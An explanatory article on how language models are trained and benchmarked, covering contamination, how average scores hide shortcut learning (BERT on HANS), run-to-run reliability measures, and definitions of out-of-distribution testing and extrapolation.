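# Testing whether language models generalise: extrapolation and out-of-distribution evaluation beyond average accuracy

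## How language models are trained and scored

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a *token*) that could come next. It can write an answer to a question by picking one token after another. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. They usually report aggregate accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

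A model with a high score may have learned a skill that carries over to new questions, or the questions may resemble its training material so closely that it could answer them without that skill. *Generalisation* is the first case, in which the model succeeds on questions outside the *training set*, the material from which it learned. The questions researchers use to score the model form the *test set*. Judging which explanation fits a given score requires a rough knowledge of what goes into the training and how the scoring works.

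### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes its training data, which most developers do not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of building the institute's model family of the same name.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model predicts each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it, and its internal numbers (its *parameters*) are adjusted to give the correct token a higher probability. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text contains the right answers. Olmo 3's pretraining text contains 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of it, and most of the rest is academic papers and program code.

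The next stage, called midtraining, is much shorter. The model trains on 100 billion tokens of selected and often machine-written material. About a fifth of it is mathematics, and the rest includes code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. This stage uses under 2% of the total tokens, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of mathematics benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8.

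At this point, a model continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good response, and train the model to predict the response. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million such pairs, and other language models wrote many of the responses. They then used preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

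The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Here the model gets a question without a model solution. It writes several attempts, and a small program compares each final answer with the reference and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, the training signal for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts is its reward minus the group's average:

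$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a question are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups of attempts.

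DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied a close variant of this scheme directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's written solutions grew steadily longer during training. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned, by this or other training, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

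The scheme needs questions that a program can mark, so developers have used it mostly for mathematics, code and other formal tasks, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) observes. Benchmark designers also prefer questions that a program can mark, so the final stage of training tends to use problems very similar to those in the benchmarks.

Models can also learn from examples in the prompt. If a user puts a few solved problems before a new one, the model tends to follow their format and method. This is called *few-shot* prompting, and prompting without examples is called *zero-shot*. The examples don't change the model's parameters, and their effect lasts only while they remain in the model's input.

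Test material can enter at any of these stages. A web crawl picks up pages that reproduce a benchmark's questions. Midtraining and fine-tuning collections often reuse older datasets. Ettinger and colleagues found entire test or validation sets in the material for Olmo 3's midtraining, and the leaks included GSM8K's questions. Reinforcement learning draws on public problem collections, which may overlap with a test. The prompt is the easiest stage to control because the tester writes it, but a model with a search tool might still look up the answers. Researchers call the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data *contamination*. Contamination does not always raise a model's score. For example, removing the leaked GSM8K material did not lower Olmo 3's score on that benchmark.

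### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark has questions, reference answers and a scoring rule. Running it requires a *harness*, the software that builds the model's prompt, sets length limits, supplies any tools and extracts the answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark GSM8K, which has 8,500 school arithmetic problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

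In one of the problems, roughly, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, sixteen people share them equally, and the model has to work out how many each person eats. The harness places this text in a prompt, which may also include a few solved problems or an instruction to end on the final answer. The model then writes something like "4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6". The harness finds the final answer in the output, removes units and punctuation, and compares the result with the reference answer. Both are 6, so the model gets one point. Aggregate accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of questions.

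The rule does not take the working into account. A model that left out the dozens and the sixteen people and just added 4 and 2 would also get 6 and earn the point. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. Such luck should average out over varied questions, but it may not if the flawed method happens to suit the way a whole test was put together.

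Small decisions about the set-up can change a score substantially. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer without written steps, its GSM8K score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Their set-up also included a calculator that took over when a model began a marked calculation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which tested many models on the same benchmarks, had them do GSM8K's arithmetic unaided, so its scores measure something somewhat different.

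In the most drastic case, a trial during Olmo 3's development, Ettinger and colleagues left special chat-formatting markers in some of the midtraining data. The resulting model printed these markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout written in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring software could no longer read the answers; the model had lost little of its arithmetic ability.

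Chance enters too. Testers usually let a model choose its tokens partly at random, with a setting called *temperature* governing how often it takes a less probable one, and so the same model may get the same question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. The usual measure for this situation is *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the questions. To estimate it, testers sample $k$ attempts at each of $n$ questions and count the correct ones, $c_i$ for question $i$:

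$$\text{pass@1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{k}$$

Ettinger and colleagues have the model attempt each AIME problem 32 times. Scores vary between runs even with identical settings. The standard deviation over three runs averaged about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.25 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Other scoring rules can give the same model a different score. Cobbe and colleagues also report how many problems a model solves at least once in 100 guesses, which can only raise its score. Another rule takes the most frequent answer among several attempts. Under that rule, DeepSeek-AI's model scored 86.7% on the AIME, compared with a pass@1 of 77.9%. A comparison between two models needs the same scoring rule and the same harness for both, and published tables do not always provide that.

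### Why a held-out test was supposed to work

The statistical argument for trusting a test score is quite short, and it is older than language models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces all of machine learning to one simple trick, splitting data into a training set and a test set.

Let $P$ be the distribution of questions that one cares about, with $x$ a question and $y$ its reference answer. Let $f$ be the model, and let $s(f(x), y)$ be 1 if the scoring rule accepts the model's answer and 0 if it does not. What one would like to know is the expected accuracy over all the questions that $P$ could produce:

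$$\text{Acc}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,s(f(x),y)\,\big]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, since it would take an endless supply of questions. But a tester can draw $n$ of them and take the average:

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(f(x_i),y_i)$$

If the draws are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed, each coming from $P$) and the model was complete before anyone drew them, then every term in the sum has expectation $\text{Acc}(f)$, and so does their average. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that scoring a fixed model is a matter of estimating a mean. The standard error is calculated as it would be for an opinion poll. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, it is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points.

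The argument is convenient because it does not depend on how the model works internally, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the test questions come from the *same distribution* as the questions of interest. In the textbook setting, the training data come from that distribution too. The second is that the test questions are *unseen*, meaning that nothing about them influenced the model.

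The textbook illustrates what happens without the second assumption with two students. Ellie has memorised every past exam paper. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets 90% of questions right whether they are old or new. Ellie scores 100% on an exam made of recycled questions, but may do badly on new ones. The recycled exam therefore ranks the students in the wrong order for predicting how they will do next year.

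Training on the web puts both assumptions in doubt. The first held reasonably well for GSM8K as Cobbe and colleagues used it, because they trained models on 7,500 problems and tested them on 1,000 more from the same writing effort, taking care that the problems were not copies of a common template. A web-trained model instead learns from trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and synthetic exercises, mixed in proportions the developer chose, and the test questions are not a random sample of that mixture. This difference between the training and test distributions is called a *distribution shift*, and its size is hard to measure. The score may still be a sound estimate of accuracy on questions similar to GSM8K's, but treating it as a measure of arithmetic reasoning in general requires assuming that GSM8K's questions are representative of other arithmetic problems.

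The second assumption, that the training and test samples are independent, can fail even if no test question is copied into the training data. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, calls this independence the warranty on a test result. It requires developers to leave the test data aside throughout the entire procedure, including tuning. In practice, developers look at benchmark scores all the time. Olmo 3's developers gave it midtraining data that included a 10.7-billion-token mathematics collection from their previous model, which they had judged by how much it improved results on the GSM8K test set. The data also included new problems in the style of MATH, a hundred for each of the 7,500 problems in that benchmark's training portion. None of this is cheating, but a test that has guided the choice of training data is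 no longer an independent check on the outcome.

To guard against this, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and did not use them until release. On the mathematics benchmarks that guided development, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B score almost the same, at 61.9 and 62.0. On the mathematics benchmark that was set aside, Olmo 3 scores 29.6 and Llama 40.3. Tuning towards the development benchmarks would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in the kinds of mathematics tested, and comparing one pair of models is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

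Language models now quickly approach the maximum score on benchmarks. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. The Olmo 3 base model solves 80.6% with about 300,000 times fewer parameters. On MATH, the institute's previous 32-billion-parameter model scored 49.2%, while Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, scored 96.2%. Three competing models scored within two points of Olmo 3.1, so the test can barely distinguish them.

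## What an average score can hide

Two models with the same benchmark score may be good at quite different things. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A score is a weighted mean of the model's accuracy on each kind of question in the test, where the weights are the shares of the test that the kinds take up.
2. Models that work by different procedures can have the same weighted mean.
3. When someone changes the weights, the scores of such models can come apart.

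So equal scores do not show that two models answer in the same way, and a score on one mix of questions does not fix the score on another. In symbols, let $w_k$ be the share of the test that consists of questions of kind $k$, and $a_k$ the model's accuracy on them. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, a_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

and many different sets of accuracies give the same sum.

Suppose a test has 80 questions of a kind that is familiar from training and 20 of an unfamiliar kind. Two models take it:

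| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Score on this test | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80% | 57.5% |
| Model B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 80% |

Both models get 80 questions right. If half the questions were familiar and half unfamiliar, A would score 57.5%, the midpoint of its 95% on familiar questions and 20% on unfamiliar ones. B would still score 80%, and neither model would have changed. With a share $w$ of familiar questions, A scores $20 + 75w$ per cent and B scores 80 per cent. They tie only at $w = 0.8$, the mix in the original test. If every question were familiar, A would win by 15 points, so the example doesn't show that B is better. Which model scores higher depends on the mix of questions, and the 80% average alone doesn't show that.

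Testers can report a separate score for each kind of question, but these scores are less precise because each uses fewer questions. The standard error of an 80% score is 4 points with 100 questions and about 9 with 20. A gap of 60 points between kinds would still be clear with 20 questions each, but a gap of 10 would not. A harder problem is knowing which kinds to separate.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the right answers on a test but is not the rule the test's designer wanted to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy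 fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

At least three rules would have solved the original test: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. No test with the same arrangement can distinguish these rules, however many pictures it has, because the pictures on which they disagree have zero weight in the weighted mean. This distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails even on new ones from the same source.

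### The word-overlap rule

The best-known case in language comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). Its models are small and old by current standards, but its design is still instructive. The task is *natural language inference*, which means predicting whether the first of two sentences implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by interpreting the passive correctly, or by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. If the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the correct answer is no, but the word-overlap rule still gives yes.

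Models usually learned this task from MNLI, whose training set has 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in it that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of the pairs it applies to. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could handle those with a second crude rule about negation.

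HANS is a test built to find out what the models had learned. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. The overlap rule gives the right answer for pairs from half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The templates cover the general rule and two narrower versions of it, in which the second sentence is either an unbroken run of words from the first or a complete clause of it. A model that guesses would score 50%.

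BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On the three versions of the rule in HANS, it scored 95%, 99% and 98% on pairs where the rule is right, but 16%, 4% and 16% on pairs where it is wrong. Three other models scored between 1% and 11% on the pairs where the rule is wrong. BERT's average over all of HANS is about 55%, which hides this difference even though HANS was built to reveal it. A model that guessed would have a similar average, but it would score about 50% on each half.

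The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes do not seem to come from an overlap rule.

The exceptions were too rare to noticeably affect the MNLI score. The 261 exceptions are 0.07% of the training pairs, so a model that got every such pair wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point on a test from the same source. The strict rule that HANS tests also cannot account for BERT's 84% on MNLI, because all the pairs it covers, including the exceptions, make up only 0.6% of the dataset. A looser tendency to answer yes when many words match might have contributed more, but HANS does not measure that tendency.

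McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 added pairs built from the HANS templates. BERT now scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn to answer these pairs correctly, but training on MNLI had done little to teach it to. It is less clear whether what it learned from the added pairs generalises. On a separate set of word-overlap pairs that make comparisons, the added training raised BERT's accuracy on the pairs that break the rule from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

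### One hundred runs of the same training

If the training data fit several rules equally well, other factors determine which one the model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that outputs the label.

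The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. But on the HANS pairs that break the general word-overlap rule, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. Even on very simple pairs, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. On MNLI, a model that uses word order and one that mostly ignores it can give almost the same labels. The data do not determine which of them training will produce, so the outcome depends on trivial details of the run. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training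 has many equally good end points and reaches one more or less arbitrarily. Later work, summarised in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), is consistent with this suggestion. It found that the runs that handled word order and the runs that failed at it had settled in separate regions of parameter space.

Underspecification does not explain every failure on HANS. On passives (such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers"), all 100 models scored between 0% and 4%, so a different random start would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues use this contrast as their diagnostic. If identically trained models share a defect, something common to all the runs is causing it, but if their results vary, the training does not determine how a model will behave. They found such variation in image recognition,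 medical imaging and predictions from health records as well as in language.

These results still hold for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) retrained it from three random starts and got averages between 1% and 10% on the pairs that break the overlap rules. The results do not show how a current model would do, since it learns from far more text and usually answers such questions without being trained on MNLI. Some evidence suggests that newer models also use cues other than the meaning of the sentences. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs, which leaves most of them close to unreadable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance performance, GPT-4o 56% and Mistral Large 3 36%. A successor of BERT trained on MNLI kept 72%. The percentages alone do not show whether the models relied on shortcuts, remembered the pairs (which have been public for years) or used real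 information in the remaining words, such as "not".

### Problems with no solution

A recent mathematics benchmark, *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights. It contains 439 new problems collected from mathematicians. The Challenge set has 340 solvable problems at graduate or research level. The other 99, the Refusal set, have no proper answer. They come from submissions that reviewers had rejected because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or allowed several answers. A model earns the point on these problems only if it identifies the flaw. A confident number counts as an error, and so does a refusal that does not engage with the mathematics.

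The table gives the average over three attempts for five of the eleven models. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Challenge | Refusal | All 439 problems pooled | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 30.1% | 34.7% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 18.6% | 29.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 13.9% | 30.0% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
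| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 5.4% |

GLM-5 and Kimi-2.5 are a real example of the pattern in models A and B. Their scores differ by about one point on the pooled problems, but by between seven and eight points with equal weighting. Kimi-2.5 is better at solving hard problems, and GLM-5 is much better at detecting broken ones.

Son and colleagues also rank the models by the share of problems they solve at least once in three attempts, this time including an easier companion set of 702 problems. Gemini-3-Pro has the highest mean over the two sets of solvable problems. When the mean also includes the flawed problems, with all three sets weighted equally, GPT-5 ranks first, GLM-5 rises three places and Kimi-2.5 drops three.

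I would not rely on every one of these shifts. With 99 flawed problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about five points, so the change at the top is much less certain than the 20-point difference between GLM-5 and Kimi-2.5.

The selection of the solvable problems also affects the scores. For most of the Challenge set, the organisers accepted a problem only if a panel of large open models had failed it. Qwen3-235B was on that panel, which partly explains its low Challenge score. Son and colleagues suggest that open models transfer less well to unpublished mathematics, but the filter would widen the gap between open and closed models even if both transferred equally well.

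The two abilities also respond differently to extra computation. When GPT-OSS-120B, another of the open models, was given a higher reasoning setting and a longer output limit, the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%. On the flawed problems, the figure fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. That is a loss of five problems, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a matching gain, even though a score pooled over both sets would have risen.

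### Failing on a kind and failing now and then

A mean over repeated attempts merges two further things. A model may fail the same questions every time, or it may fail different questions each time. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly on a single attempt. The usual measure, pass@1, estimates the average of the $p_i$. Now take one model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, and another that solves every question half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. If each model tries every question three times and a question counts only when all three attempts succeed, the consistent model still scores 50% and the erratic one scores 12.5%. Researchers write this stricter measure as pass^k:

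$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}$$

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of consistency that scores consistent failure the same as consistent success. It is the average across tasks of $(2\hat{p}_i - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed success rate on task $i$. It equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds on exactly half of its attempts at every task.

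An average score can understate how much two models differ in reliability. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3 on 57.4%, a gap of nine points. The gap grew to thirty points when a task counted only if the model completed it on all 20 attempts, with Claude Opus 5 at 47.5% and Kimi-K3 at 17.6%.

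Claude Opus 5 completes nearly half of the tasks in all 20 attempts and succeeds about 36% of the time on the rest, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, and its attempts were independent, it would complete hardly any task 20 times in a row. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B is the opposite case. It completes 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its result depends on the run for almost four tasks in five.

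*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, gives a clear example of agents failing on a particular kind of task. In one category, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred when the agents retried the same tasks. In other categories, results varied from run to run for some agents and hardly at all for others.

Both patterns occur among Soohak's flawed problems. GLM-5 averages 49.5% on them but spots the flaw at least once in three attempts on 73.7%, so much of its shortfall is unreliability. Qwen3-235B spots the flaw on only 5.1%, even with three attempts. Son and colleagues report that no model exceeds 50% on this set. That is true of the average scores, but six of the eleven models pass 50% if one success in three is enough. Which figure matters depends on how the model is used. Extra attempts can help with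 an erratic model if someone can recognise the right answer, but they do little for a model that consistently fails on a kind of problem.

A single run cannot separate these cases, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that published pass@1 figures too often come from one run. A stable average can also hide changes on individual tasks. In the repeated runs of *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), gains and losses on individual tasks nearly cancelled in the overall mean, but only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

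### When the average is the right number

Defenders of averages reasonably argue that a model's accuracy in use is also an average, weighted by how often people ask each kind of question. If the test has the same mix of questions, its average is the number users need. Someone whose questions are 80% familiar will get 80% correct answers from both model A and model B, so they have no reason to care how the models differ.

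If a benchmark's mix of questions does not match the mix in real use, reweighting the scores may be enough. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting the benchmark's score for each domain by that domain's share of real use, as estimated from usage logs. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) instead drops questions until the spread of difficulty is close to what the tester wants.

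I think the reply is correct, but only under demanding conditions. Somebody has to know the mix in use, and it has to stay roughly the same. All errors also have to be about equally serious, which is false if one is a formatting slip and another deletes a customer's files (a contrast from Rabanser and colleagues). People who need the same task done every day without fail will care about pass^k more than about the average.

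Reweighting also requires the test to contain enough questions of the kind that matters, and someone to have labelled them. The MNLI development set on which the 100 BERT models looked identical has 9,815 pairs. At the rate found in the training data, only six or seven of them would contradict the word-overlap rule. That is far too few for a separate score, and nobody would have known to pick them out before suspecting the rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had to guess what the models might be doing and then write sentences that would expose it.

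## What "out-of-distribution" and "extrapolation" mean for a model trained on the web

Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for a model when they come from a different distribution than its training data, so the term only makes sense relative to a particular training set. HANS, the test that exposed BERT's word-overlap rule, set the same task as BERT's training data, MNLI, but used different sentences. It was OOD for a BERT model trained on MNLI, but stopped being OOD once the training included pairs from the same templates. It is much harder to tell which data are OOD for a model trained on trillions of tokens from the web.

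### Types of shift

The joint distribution of questions $x$ and answers $y$ is a product of two factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ describes how often each question occurs. The factor $p(y\mid x)$ describes which answers go with it, and so defines the task. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, name three shifts according to which factor differs between training and test:

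| Shift | Questions | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$ | $p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$ | A model that learned to tell good reviews from bad ones meets reviews of a product that did not exist before |
| Label | $p_{\text{test}}(x) = p_{\text{train}}(x)$ | $p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$ | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara |
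| Full | $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$ | $p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$ | A model that learned to translate French into English has to translate German into Dutch |

Other researchers call a label shift a *concept shift*. Such a shift can also happen over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word becoming slang for something good.

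Under a label shift, the same input has contradictory answers in training and test, so it is unclear what a model should do. The usual remedy is to put the missing information into the input. For example, adding the product type turns "it doesn't run" into two different inputs, "Mascara review: it doesn't run" and "Software review: it doesn't run", which changes the label shift into a covariate shift. Prompts for language models routinely add such information by stating the task along with the question.

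A change of harness can also be a distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, counts the scoring rule, the goals and the form of the interaction as part of the distribution on which a language model is tested. A model might do badly on familiar questions because it has to answer them through an unfamiliar tool.

### Five questions about a generalisation test

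The type of shift is one of five axes in the taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues. The table applies all five to McCoy and colleagues' experiment with BERT.

| Axis | What it records | Categories | BERT on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why someone runs the test | Practical, cognitive (comparison with people), intrinsic (did the model learn the intended task?), fairness | Intrinsic |
| Type of generalisation | What should carry over | Compositional, structural (grammar), across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | Robustness |
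| Type of shift | Which factor differs | Covariate, label, full, assumed, multiple | Covariate |
| Source of shift | Where the difference comes from | Naturally different texts, a deliberate split of natural text, one generated part, all data generated | Generated test against natural training data |
| Locus of shift | Between which stages it occurs | Training to test, fine-tuning to its test, pretraining to training, pretraining to test, several | Fine-tuning to its test |

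If someone gave HANS to a current model without first training it on MNLI, the locus would change, because the comparison would be between the test and the pretraining data. HANS has been public since 2019, so the pretraining data may contain it. Unless someone checks, the shift is what Hupkes and colleagues call *assumed*, meaning that the tester believes the training and test data differ but has not verified it.

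Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. Practical motives were the most common, and only 3% of the experiments were motivated by fairness. More than 30% tested generalisation across domains, such as from news to medical text. The vast majority dealt with covariate shift, and most examined only one stage of training. Almost half used naturally different texts, while 11% used only generated data.

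The review also found designs that did not fit their purpose. More than a fifth of the practically motivated studies used artificial splits or fully generated data, although very few studies had compared results on generated data with results on natural text. The share of assumed shifts had also risen in preceding years, mostly in tests that put questions directly to a pretrained model. Hupkes and colleagues suspect this is because training corpora are large and often unpublished. They selected papers by searching titles and abstracts for forms of "generalise", so the percentages may not hold for studies that use other words, such as "transfer".

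### Extrapolation and the convex hull

People often call success on unfamiliar data *extrapolation* and success on familiar data *interpolation*. A geometric definition seems to make this distinction exact. It treats every example as a point in space. The *convex hull* of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

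Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition fails to separate easy cases from hard ones, because in high dimensions nearly every new point is outside. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that $N$ training points $x_i$ lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin in $d$ dimensions, and that $y = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ is a point in their hull. Then

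$$\lVert y\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(y\cdot x_i) \le \max_i\,(y\cdot x_i)$$

so $\lVert y\rVert^2 \le y\cdot x_i$ for at least one training point. This inequality holds exactly when $y$ lies in the smaller ball that has the line from the origin to $x_i$ as its diameter. The smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most $1/2^d$ of the large one. There are $N$ such balls, and together they contain the whole hull, which therefore fills at most $N/2^d$ of the space. In 100 dimensions, a trillion training points cover less than a billionth of a billionth of the ball.

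Balestriero and colleagues instead use a theorem by Bárány and Füredi to conclude that interpolation becomes likely at $2^{d/2}/d$ points. By the bound above, even that many points would fill almost none of the ball, so the true requirement is higher, which strengthens their case.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real data, which do not fill a ball evenly. They took the 512 numbers with which a trained network represents each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept a random selection of those numbers. The share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures was 90% with 10 numbers per picture, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since networks classify many of these test pictures correctly, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate that a model will fail.

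Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that they measured in the wrong space. Suppose the activity of two neurons traces a curve as a stimulus varies, and the training data are two points on that curve. Their hull is the straight line between them, so every other point on the arc between them is outside the hull, even though it is intermediate along the curve. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last layer of several small image classifiers from 128 numbers to 8 or even 4 with almost no loss of accuracy, and in the compressed space most test pictures lay inside the hull.

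The two papers reach different conclusions about whether networks interpolate, but both conclude that being inside the hull predicts performance poorly. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to individual training points predicted accuracy better. The hull definition is even less useful for text, because sentences have no natural coordinates. Anyone using it must first choose a way to turn sentences into points, and that choice can determine whether a sentence falls inside the hull.

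The difficulty goes away when the tester names a single dimension, such as the number of digits in a sum or the depth of nested brackets. The hull is then the interval from the smallest to the largest value in training. If the training sums had up to 40 digits, a sum with 41 is outside, however the inputs are represented. Extrapolation in this sense means success beyond the training range on the named dimension, and tests with longer problems measure it.

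A test input can differ from the training data in a way that the training examples never differed from each other. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for points outside even the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the training points span. If every training problem is an addition, a longer addition requires extrapolation in length, but a multiplication changes the operation, which never varied in training.

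### When nobody can check the training data

Whether a test is OOD depends on the training data, which most developers do not publish. Even published data would not fully settle the question, because the answer also depends on how closely a test must match the data to count as in-distribution. Nearly every new paragraph is OOD if the match must be word for word, but almost none is if the paragraph only has to belong to a broad category, such as school arithmetic or legal English. Measures of *transfer distance*, the degree to which a test question differs from a given training example, avoid this all-or-nothing choice, but they require access to the training example.

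*Contextures* (2025), a theoretical study of how models learn representations, assumes that pretraining data is so large and broad that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from it. It concludes that it is enough to study *subpopulation shift*, in which the kinds of data stay the same and only their proportions change. The assumption may be wrong for exactly the questions that a generalisation test should include.

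Another response is to estimate how much a benchmark overlaps with training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text, compared its material with the training data of open models. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the open models had an overlap of no more than 5%. The paper uses this result to argue that its questions are OOD for closed models as well. This assumes that closed models have similar training data, which outsiders cannot confirm.

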